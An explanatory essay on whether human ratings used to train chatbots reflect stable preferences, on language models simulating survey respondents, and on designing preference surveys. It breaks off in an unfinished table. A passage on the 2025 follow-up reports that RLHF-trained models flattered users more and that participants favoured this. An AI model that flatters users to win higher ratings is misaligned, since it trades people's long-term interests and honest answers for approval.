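People who rate an AI's responses have an advantage over most survey respondents because they can see what they are judging. But the model usually wrote the response seconds earlier, so raters cannot already have an opinion of it. They may have long-standing tastes, such as a dislike of flattery, but they have to work out their rating on the spot. Companies use these ratings to train their models, so it matters whether raters would give similar ratings the next day.

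### From ratings to a trained model

In RLHF, raters either score single responses or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. A common kind of reward model gives each response a score r and assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference between two scores:

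P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters choose A 75% of the time, the model will learn a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The gap is the same whether 75 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, or 50 firmly prefer A and the other 50 toss a coin. A developer who collects one judgement per person cannot tell these cases apart. The developer might offer two versions of its chatbot in the first case, but in the second, half of the judgements are random.

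Much of the evidence on this problem comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries answered a survey about what they wanted from an AI. Most of them then held several conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to avoid anchoring. They then continued with their favourite model and rated two of its responses at each turn.

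### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A nonattitude is a rating from someone who has no preference about the response. A constructed preference, in their narrow sense of the term, is a rating that depends on which consideration the rater happened to think of. A measurement artifact is a rating that results from a fault in the task or from the rater misreading it. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if her view is still unsettled.

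To find examples, they searched PRISM for cases where a person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same message, differed by at least 15 points. They found 44 and classified them by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example of an answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | 25 | A correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
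| Measurement artifact | 4 | The user's own question, repeated word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The categories depend heavily on the subject of the conversation. The team generally called a case a nonattitude when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so they put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries in that category. This is a reasonable guess, though inattention could also explain such scores. Since the team collected only cases of disagreement, the 44 cases don't show how often people repeat their scores.

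Some of the 44 may not come from separate occasions. PRISM participants rated two responses from one model at each later turn, and a model sometimes writes the same thing twice. One participant sent a thank-you message that mentioned tips on investing money, and scored two identical replies 100 and 50. She probably saw both copies side by side. Someone who sees two identical answers and thinks she is supposed to pick one may deliberately give them different scores.

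In a broader search of PRISM for similar items, the team counted 683 pairs, of which 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have preferred one response because it was better.

PluriHarms, their second dataset, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the team compared requests it considered equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. The largest gap in averages, 79.6 against 64.7, was between two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output. The first sounds more like sabotage, so a careful rater might score it higher. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app,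 the averages were nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3), although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions, so averaging over many raters would remove most of them.

The team also ran a small survey of their own, which adds very little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded requests, and two of them (13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The results are also hard to reconcile. The average shifts for the two pairs had a mean of 17.7 points and a standard deviation of 11.5, which implies shifts of roughly 10 and 26 points. If only two people moved by 15 points or more, an average shift of 26 would require both to move almost the full scale and everyone else to move nearly 15 points in the same direction.

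### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms dataset changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6% of cases, and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. If so, a developer's choice of raters could change which requests a chatbot refuses.

However, "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. The team sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in random groups of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

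In an invented example, Grace and Helen rate five questions about drugs, from mild to dangerous, and five about cooking. Grace gives every drug question 90 and every cooking question 10. Her ratings do not vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Helen gives 90 to the two most dangerous drug questions and 10 to everything else. Her ratio for drugs is about 1.7, which counts as very inconsistent, even if she follows a clear rule and would give the same ratings next week. She is also more permissive, with an average rating of 26 to Grace's 50.

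The real raters showed the same pattern. Those with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and her average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But people who judge case by case, like Helen, may simply find fewer requests harmful.

The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To test the verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view. The verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the consistent half instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The headline 18.6% would fit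 either the 17 changes out of about 91 requests or the combined 28 out of about 150. If the dataset has about 150 requests, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half might also change some close verdicts, so a fair test would compare the two.

Age, income, politics and other traits barely predicted who would count as inconsistent, so this filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular social group. But it removes more of the permissive raters, so it could exclude their point of view. Showing people some of the same items again is a safer way to find noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters would improve the trained models.

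### The same moral choices over two weeks

Even careful people can give inconsistent answers in a proper retest. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as their years on the waiting list and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed all the attention checks.

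On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. Each choice appeared six to ten times, so someone answering by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time. Most participants therefore had a fairly steady preference, though few had probably ever faced such a decision. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided between the patients.

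People changed their answers more often when a choice was close by their own standards and when they considered more of the facts. They also changed them somewhat more often when they took longer to decide. Excluding everyone who changed their answers would therefore exclude some people who had weighed a hard choice carefully.

Some participants relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, as people seem to do with practice in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments. A developer should ignore changes due to tiredness but follow those due to learning, and the choices alone do not show what caused a change.

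The study covered moral choices, so the rates may not apply to ratings of chatbots, but the problem for training is probably similar. In the study, models trained to predict one person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for lasting preferences in PRISM. Before their conversations, participants had rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, safe, creative and so on. The team compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of 29,347 responses, contrasting each response only with others to the same message.

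Someone who cares most about facts should reward factual answers more than other people do. To test this, the team first measured each answer's attributes using features of its text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases like "be careful" for safety. With these measures, stated priorities had no detectable effect on how much people rewarded each attribute. When a person placed an attribute one standard deviation higher among her priorities, its weight in her ratings rose by an average of only 0.09 points (standard error 0.08).

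The team then measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, the weight rose by 0.93 points (standard error 0.23). People who placed a high priority on an attribute tended to give higher ratings to models that others thought were strong on it.

The difference most likely arose because most of the text features were poor measures. Participants did not find answers with more figures and names noticeably more factual, but they did find longer answers more factual. A person can sincerely want facts, and rate answers that seem factual to her higher, without favoring figures and names. The mismatch with text features is therefore weak evidence that people made up their priorities.

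Averaging many people's perceptions also removes noise, which may explain part of the improvement. The result could also arise if everyone prefers the better models, which others rate highly on every attribute. To test this, Chen and colleagues matched each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, such as a priority on facts with perceived creativity. The average effect disappeared (−0.06), so general quality cannot explain the result.

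PRISM also randomised the order of its questions about stated priorities and found no clear order effect. An attribute's average importance when it appeared first differed by at most 1.4 points out of 100 from its average in any later position. This suggests that people were not just reacting to where a question appeared. But the test did not separate the effects of particular neighbouring questions, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

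Of the twelve text features the team measured, length had the strongest link with ratings, although the survey included no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer got about 5.6 more points. People differed in how much they favored longer answers, and part of that difference lasted from one conversation to the next. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

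This taste is much harder to measure in one person. The median participant had only six conversations, and the weight people gave to length varied about as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. When the team estimated each person's weight separately from two random halves of their conversations, the correlation between the two estimates was only about 0.02. The correlation was still only 0.04 in simulations that assumed lasting differences between people of the size the team had found, so a low correlation does not rule out a real taste. However, the evidence for lasting differences depends on one statistical model, and with a less precise method the team could not rule out that there were none.

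### The same people two years later

In September 2025, about 22 months after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned for the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. The share who used chatbots every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. Despite this new experience, 92% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences.

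Participants saw their own words before they answered, which makes it easy to agree, and 47% edited the text when they had the chance, though usually only slightly. People can also keep a broad preference for years while changing their minds about what it requires. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 original descriptions and found that 49% asked for truthfulness. Some of these people wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views.

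Checking whether the 2023 ratings predict what the same people like in 2025 is more informative. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of Meta's Llama model on everyone's ratings (the pooled model) and a personalised version that also used each individual's own ratings. In blind comparisons, participants preferred the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original Llama's 22.0%, and that of a model given only a description of the participant 17.7%. If the 2023 ratings had been pure noise, training on them should not have produced answers that people preferred two years later.

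Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. After full conversations, participants rated the personalised model only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Both trained models also wrote longer answers, and every extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose it. The pooled model's advantage shrank sharply once the researchers adjusted for length. The trained models also flattered users more and acted more like friends, and participants tended to favour both behaviours. People don't always endorse their lasting preferences on reflection, and someone who enjoys flattery in an hour-long experiment may be worse off after a year of it.

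Individual judgements were less steady, even within one sitting. Participants both rated and ranked the four models after talking to them, and their favourite was the same by both methods 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When people have no clear favourite, a small change in how they answer can change which model comes first.

Preferences that a rater shares with most other people are probably the most lasting part of her ratings. One of these is a liking for longer answers, which appeared in both 2023 and 2025. Her broad priorities also seem fairly stable, as does her own taste for length, though the evidence for the latter is weaker. Her exact score for one answer is a much poorer guide to what she will prefer later. A developer can therefore learn what people generally like by collecting a few ratings from each of many raters. To learn what one user likes, it would need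 many more ratings from her, or it could ask her directly about things like length.

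## Language models as simulated survey respondents

Developers can learn what people like from ratings only once there is a product to rate. Before then, some companies now begin with simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. The method is very cheap. For *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had fourteen models answer 68 questions for 100 profiles each, at a total cost of $1.27.

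### From a persona to an answer

A simulation starts with a persona, which is a short description of a person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) includes the persona of a college-educated white American man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat. The researcher puts the persona, the question and the possible answers in a prompt and asks the model to reply as that person. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the researcher can draw one answer or record all the probabilities. Repeating this with a few hundred personas produces a simulated survey.

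Researchers often base the personas on real respondents so that they can compare each simulated answer with what the real person said. Some personas contain only age, sex and education. Others, sometimes called digital twins, include interview transcripts or hundreds of the person's earlier answers.

A simulated survey can go wrong in two ways. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) gives the example of a company forecasting demand for a household product. The personas may include too many young city dwellers, which the company can fix by giving them less weight. The model may also exaggerate how much young city dwellers want the product. Weighting cannot fix that error, and the company can discover it only by surveying real young city dwellers.

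### Turning a written reaction into a rating

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number from 1 to 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tried this with ideas for personal care products. The models nearly always answered 3, while most real consumers had chosen 4 or 5. The team then developed semantic-similarity rating, which lets the model answer in words:

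1. The model receives a persona and a slide describing the product, and writes a short reply about how likely it is to buy it.
2. A second model turns the reply into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The second model does the same for five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, ranging from a purchase being very unlikely to very likely.
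4. A program calculates how closely the reply's vector lines up with each anchor's vector (1 means they point the same way).
5. The program subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability for each point on the scale.

The table shows steps 4 and 5 with invented similarities for a fairly keen reply.

| Point on the scale | Similarity to anchor | After subtracting the lowest | Probability |
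|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 32.5% |

The average rating is about 4.0. All five anchors are about buying something, so their vectors are similar even when their meanings are opposite. Without the subtraction, the probabilities in this example would all lie between 17% and 23%. However, the subtraction always gives one point on the scale a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the results from six sets of anchors.

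### The test on 57 consumer surveys

The team, from the company PyMC Labs and the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive, had 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had each rated one product idea. They created a simulated consumer to match each real one, then checked whether the simulated ratings had the same spread as the real ones and whether the same products scored higher.

They measured the second with a score they call correlation attainment. They randomly split the people in each survey into two halves, calculated each product's average rating in both, and correlated the two sets of averages. This correlation shows how well one group of people reproduces another group's results. They then correlated the simulated averages with those of one half and divided the result by the correlation between the halves. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times. A score of 90% means that the simulated averages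 correlated with one half's averages 90% as strongly as the other half's did.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Similarity of spread is 1 when the simulated and real ratings have identical distributions.

| Method | Similarity of spread | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 0.26 | 82% |
| Model writes a reply, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| Semantic-similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

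Asking for a number gave very unrealistic ratings, but it still ranked the products fairly well, because the occasional 2s went to weaker products and the occasional 4s to stronger ones. When the team left the demographic details out of the prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the spread of ratings became more realistic (0.91), but attainment fell from 92% to 50%, even with the best set of anchors. A company that only checked whether its simulated ratings looked realistic would have chosen the version that ranked products worse.

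To test whether the simulation used more than broad facts about each product, the team trained an ordinary statistical model on half of the surveys, using people's demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. This model reached 65%, compared with 88% for semantic-similarity rating on the same task. The simulation evidently drew on the details of the product ideas, although the statistical model was trained on only 28 surveys.

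There are two reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. Maier and colleagues adjusted the anchor statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so they do not know how well the anchors would work on others. The products were also familiar in kind. A body wash with scents for different moods would be a similar concept. Nobody has used that product, but people know what body wash is and have written many reviews of it. Maier and colleagues think the method probably worked because people had already discussed similar products, and they warn against relying on it where the training data contain little such discussion.

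### How high a score can go

A simulation can attain a higher correlation than the one between the two human halves, although Maier and colleagues describe that as the maximum. Chance errors in both halves lower the correlation between them. A simulation that gave every product's true average would be affected by the errors in only one half.

The same mistake is larger for individuals. Suppose each answer is the sum of a person's stable view and a passing influence, and the passing influences on two occasions are unrelated. A retest correlation of 0.35, about what the Dutch carbon capture survey found, then means that stable views account for 35% of the variation in answers. The correlation between people's stable views and their answers on either occasion is the square root of this share, about 0.59. A simulation that predicted everyone's stable view perfectly could not achieve a higher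 correlation with their answers unless it also predicted the passing influences.

A simulation whose answers correlate at 0.50 with people's answers has reached 85% of the limit (0.50/0.59). Dividing by the retest correlation itself gives 143% (0.50/0.35), which wrongly suggests that the simulation has exceeded the limit. The two calculations differ most when people's answers are unreliable, as they tend to be for unfamiliar products.

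| Retest correlation | Limit | Score of 0.50 as a share of the limit | Score of 0.50 divided by the retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 85% | 143% |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 65% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 56% | 63% |

For the 57 surveys, the published figures imply that the two human halves correlated at roughly 0.75 to 0.8. A perfect simulation would then have an attainment of 112% to 115%. The actual attainment was 90%, or about 80% of that maximum, which is still a good result.

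Two well-known scores for digital twins have a similar problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans and built a simulation of each. Park's team divided the simulations' accuracy by how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, and got 85%. Another team got 88% for experiments in behavioural economics.

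Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. If asked twice, she will give the same answer both times 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always gave her usual answer would match her 80% of the time and score 80/68, or 118%. A coin toss would match her 50% of the time and score 50/68, or 74%. Random guessing does worse on questions with more options, so the published scores may well be impressive, but it is hard to tell without knowing how a much simpler method would have scored.

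### Predicting people and ranking products

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared language model simulations with a simple table of the most common answer in each demographic group. On questions from a survey of American attitudes, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, and four language models predicted between 50% and 59%. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table predicted 39% correctly and the models between 17% and 28%. The models were much better at estimating the distribution of answers across a whole population, especially when the prompt asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer.

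Newer models do not seem to solve this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 language models on a survey of Lithuanian employees, including releases from autumn 2026. In five of ten product lines, the newest version resembled the real sample less than an earlier version did. The fourteen models in the $1.27 test were of a different kind that returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that all fourteen predicted individuals' answers worse than applying the overall answer frequencies to everyone. Even a statistical model trained on real answers and the same profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1%. Age, job and education don't reveal much about how a person will answer, so a better language model would still need more information about each person.

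In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave language models more information about each respondent, including their trust in institutions and whether they encountered AI at work. The data came from a 2024 survey of attitudes to AI and digital technology in the 27 European Union countries, and each analysis included between 10,935 and 12,583 people. The table shows how closely the answers of four language models matched the real ones, compared with those of a random forest, a statistical method trained on other respondents' real answers.

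| Correlation with real answers | General views of AI | Effects of AI on work | Specific uses at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, language models | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Individuals, random forest | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Country averages, language models | 0.48 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.19 to 0.65 |

The specific uses included recruitment, monitoring staff and automated dismissal. All four models overstated Europeans' hostility to these uses, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale. Encountering AI at work was the best predictor of these attitudes among real people, but it ranked fourth in the answers from Claude, the most accurate of the four models for individuals. Perhaps the models' answers reflected too much of what people write about being monitored or fired by software, and too little of what it is like to work with it. If so, the problem should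 be worse for a product that hardly anyone has written about from experience.

The simulations usually ranked age and education groups correctly, but they often exaggerated the gaps between them. Chen and colleagues found simulated gaps two to four times as large as the real ones. In at least half of the cases, a company using the simulation to find the most enthusiastic group would have picked the wrong one.

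Ranking products is a different task from predicting individual people's preferences. A model that gave every persona the same answer could not tell a product's fans from its critics, but it could still rank the products correctly. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested ranking with 29 studies in which 2,073 people chose between designs for things like apps and websites. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite as people in 53% of 78 tasks, and GPT-5.2 in 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

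Two groups of real people would not always prefer the same design either. The studies had about 71 participants each. If 55% of the public prefers one of two designs, a sample of 71 people will favour that design about 80% of the time, so two such samples will agree about 68% of the time. Simulations that agreed with people 65% of the time would therefore be nearly as good as a second group of people when preferences were this close, but much worse when people had a clear favourite. Kuric and colleagues also found that the simulated votes were usually spread more evenly between the designs than the real ones, so the simulations tended to understate how strongly people preferred the winner.

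### Simulated answers to changed questions

A company might also use simulated respondents to test different wordings or advertisements. This works only if a change affects the simulation roughly as it affects people. Bang and colleagues checked this against an earlier experiment, in which people saw news stories about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated government spending in five areas. On average, a story moved people's answers on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations. When the language models Qwen and Gemma were given demographic personas, the stories moved Qwen's answers by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45.

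Across all the combinations of stories and spending areas, Qwen's shifts had a correlation of 0.85 with the human shifts. This is encouraging if the goal is only to find out which message works best. However, part of the correlation may just reflect that stories about crime affect opinions on crime more than opinions on health care, which is easy to predict without a simulation.

Under the sampling model, one possible reason for the overreaction is that a persona made of six demographic facts gives the language model little else to weigh against a news story. Consistent with this, the shift on Qwen fell to between 0.39 and 0.48 when Bang and colleagues added values, political interest and views on particular issues to the personas. Another possible reason is that a language model processes every word of a story, while people skim.

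Dividing all simulated effects by six would not reliably correct the exaggeration, which differed between models and may differ between topics. Simulations also tend to show effects where there are none. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A company that tests a new slogan this way may therefore find an effect even if the slogan makes no difference to people.

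In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that language models' survey answers also depended strongly on the order and labelling of the options. When they adjusted for this, the answers moved closer to an even split, so some of the apparent opinion came from an option's position on the list. Researchers can shuffle the options so that position doesn't favour one answer, but there may be little opinion left. The study tested older models, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order and labelling.

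*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) measured acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, in 37 models by combining their answers to statements and to the opposites of those statements. On average, the models agreed slightly more than the Lithuanian employees used for comparison, by 0.24 standard deviations. But individual models ranged from 0.54 below the human level to 1.26 above it, so no single correction would work for all of them.

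The models' answers varied too little, which was a more consistent fault. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the middle 17 points more often. A simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across the questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. In Bang and colleagues' tests, simulated opinions on unrelated political issues were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real Americans, because the personas mostly followed their party.

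Bang and colleagues found that obvious remedies, such as making the model answer more randomly or telling it that real people hold mixed views, made the simulated people less predictable without making them differ more from each other. After the researchers applied such remedies, Qwen's personas switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions when asked twice. Real people switched on 8% over ten days.

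In the Lithuanian study, by contrast, 23 of 31 models repeated their answers at least as reliably as people do. This consistency is less reassuring in models than in people, since a model may repeat an answer only because it received the same prompt twice.

### When nobody has used the product

A language model answering questions about an unfamiliar product is given the same name and description as a human respondent, and its training data are full of references to the films, news stories and familiar products that people would think of. It could therefore be quite good at reproducing the opinions that people make up on the spot about a care robot. The simulation passes its test if it matches the survey, for example if 55% of both the public and the simulated sample call the robot beneficial. A hospital still could not tell from either figure whether patients will accept being lifted by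 the robot.

Simulations seem to reproduce even survey answers less well when the question is new. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which simulated results were within about 4 percentage points of the real ones for a question that pollsters often ask, but 10 to 18 points off for new questions about immigration. They also cite a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5 overestimated by a factor of about three what people said they would pay for a built-in projector. GPT-4o's estimates were close to people's answers, so better models may reduce this kind of error. However, the study only tested the models against what people said they would pay, not what they actually paid.

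A simulation can match a survey closely and still be useless for predicting what people will do. Suppose that, across a set of new products, simulated ratings correlate at 0.9 with survey ratings, and survey ratings correlate at 0.3 with how much people later use the products. The correlation between simulated ratings and use could then be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69. If the simulation's errors are uncorrelated with use, the correlation is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and even a perfect match with the survey would raise it only to 0.3.

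The range includes values above 0.3, so a simulation could in principle predict use better than the survey does. A language model has read thousands of complaints about the practical problems that people overlook when they first rate a care robot, so it might do better if asked to forecast how many hospitals will still be using the robot in a year than if asked to play a patient. This idea is reasonable, but the tests by Maier, Kuric and D'Ecclesiis and their colleagues provide no evidence for it, because they compared simulations only with what people said or chose in a survey.

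To test this, researchers would need a model whose training ended before the products launched. They would record its forecasts for many new products, survey people at the same time, and compare both with actual use a year later. Testing a current model on last year's products would be easier but misleading, because its training data may include their sales. Hullman and colleagues raise the same concern about published experiments, whose results a model may have memorised. They add that matching the results of past studies does not guarantee that a model will match those of a new one.

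### The case for early screening

Defenders of simulated respondents do not usually propose launching products based on simulated answers alone. Maier and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents to narrow down a long list of ideas and saving human panels for the most promising. Hullman and colleagues also accept using simulations to decide which studies to run, for example by finding confusing instructions before researchers pay human participants.

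A rough calculation shows why screening is attractive. Suppose a company has 20 ideas and can afford to test five with people. If it picks five at random, it has a 25% chance of including the idea people would like best. If it picks the five with the highest simulated ratings, and these correlate with people's ratings at 0.72, as in the personal care study, the chance rises to about 80%. Even a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 45%. Both estimates assume that the ratings follow a bell curve. The simulation can be wrong about many of the ideas and still be worth its tiny cost, because people then test the ones it selects.

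Simulated respondents also give longer explanations than real ones. Real consumers in the 57 surveys often wrote only short comments like "It's good", while simulated ones raised concerns about price, effectiveness and side effects. A product team can check these concerns whether or not any real customer shares them. In the design tests, though, Kuric and colleagues found the simulated explanations generic and too full of praise.

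A human panel can correct the simulation's mistakes only on the ideas it is shown. If a simulation underrates ideas that resemble nothing in its training data, the company will consistently reject its most original ideas without finding out. The 80% figure assumes that errors are equally likely for all ideas, which is most doubtful for really new products. A company could guard against this by also sending the panel a few randomly chosen low-rated ideas.

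Simulated answers can also supplement a human survey. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called statistical calibration, in which researchers get real and simulated answers for a small group of people and use the difference to correct a much larger simulated sample. For example, if the small group's real ratings average 3.9 and its simulated ratings average 3.5, the simulation is 0.4 too low, so an average of 3.4 in the large sample is corrected to 3.8. The correction depends on the small group being representative. When Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's opinions affected whether they responded, the 95% confidence intervals from a related correction almost never contained the true value.

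The better a simulation predicts individuals' answers, the fewer real respondents are needed after calibration. The highest correlation D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found for a language model was 0.40. At that level, 100 real people plus an unlimited number of simulated ones give an average about as precise as 119 real people would, since 100/(1 − 0.40²) is about 119. If people's answers have a retest correlation of only 0.35, even a simulation that perfectly predicted everyone's stable view would raise the equivalent sample to only 154 people.

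## How to design a survey test of an unfamiliar AI product

Suppose a company is developing an AI agent that manages a household's bills. It reads each bill, pays it from the customer's bank account, queries charges that look wrong and suggests cheaper suppliers. The company may want to know how people will react to an advertisement for the agent, what they would think of it once they understood it, or how many would pay for it. Each of these questions needs a different test with real people, though simulated respondents might help the company find confusing instructions.

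To learn about first reactions, the company should tell people no more than an advertisement would, because further facts could change the reaction. To learn about considered views, it has to supply those facts, for instance with an information-choice questionnaire, or let people use the agent. A sales forecast should imitate the purchase as closely as possible, including the price and the alternatives. Encouraging careful thought can make the forecast worse because, as Carson and Groves (2011) point out in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, people often put much less effort into decisions in real markets than into answering a survey.

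### A building code for preferences

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring a constructed preference to architecture, which builds values, rather than archaeology, which uncovers existing ones. They argue that researchers therefore need a "building code", a set of guidelines to prevent common faults in how people construct preferences. The code depends on whether the aim is to design a sound valuation or to predict behaviour. For example, a single price that customers will see on a website may act as an anchor. A forecast should include that price, while a study of what the agent is worth to people should try to limit its influence.

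Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) had already used the architect comparison in *Valuing Environmental Resources* to criticise surveys that ask what clean air or a wetland is worth in dollars. They argue that people can care strongly about such things without having any dollar value in mind. In a 1979 experiment, people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society. One group's standard was $1 million and the other's was $10,000. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as serious as its standard, and the second group rated it 0.89 times. The two groups' average ratings for the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94, but the dollar values they implied differed by a factor of about 100. People might likewise agree that avoiding a missed payment matters more than saving ten minutes, but have no idea whether the bill agent is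 worth $3 or $30 a month.

Gregory and colleagues propose criteria for a defensible method, and three of them apply easily to the bill agent:

- Describe the thing in terms of the qualities that matter to people, and find out beforehand what those are. People find it hard to weigh a complex object as a whole and tend to neglect aspects that nobody mentions. The company could interview a few dozen people who pay bills, who might care less about saving time than about who is liable for a mistaken payment.
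- Keep refusals to a minimum. In one study, 35% of respondents either would not name a price for cleaner air or put it at zero while showing elsewhere that they valued it highly. Someone who says she would pay nothing for the agent may dislike it, or may think that her bank should provide it free.
- Leave out considerations that are irrelevant to the purpose. A court valuing a damaged habitat may have to ignore how much people detest the company that damaged it. Similarly, the company should hide its name if it wants to compare two designs, but show it if it wants to forecast sales.

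### Before the main question

The survey should begin by asking whether people have heard of software that pays bills by itself, and whether they have used any. These questions have to come before the product description, or people may confuse what they have just read with what they already knew. The company can then report results separately for people who had some experience with such software and people who first learned of it from the survey. The survey can also ask which brands people have heard of and include an invented one in the list. If 8% claim to have heard of the invented brand, some of the claims about real products are probably false too.

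The main question needs a "don't know" option, which removes some of the least certain answers. A separate option for mixed feelings would distinguish people who are torn from people who have never thought about the product. Neither option eliminates pseudo-opinions, as the Dutch carbon capture surveys showed, but together they make it less likely that people took a side only because they had no other option.

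A company that wants considered views can also add a warm-up, the simplest being a list of the forms each feature could take. In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) thought that someone who reads that backpacks may be nylon, canvas or rubber will automatically think "I like nylon", and that this small judgement will protect her from irrelevant influences when she chooses a backpack. They tested this in four experiments with between 68 and 204 students each. The table shows how many percentage points each influence added to the share choosing the option it was expected to favour.

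| Irrelevant influence | Without a list | With a list |
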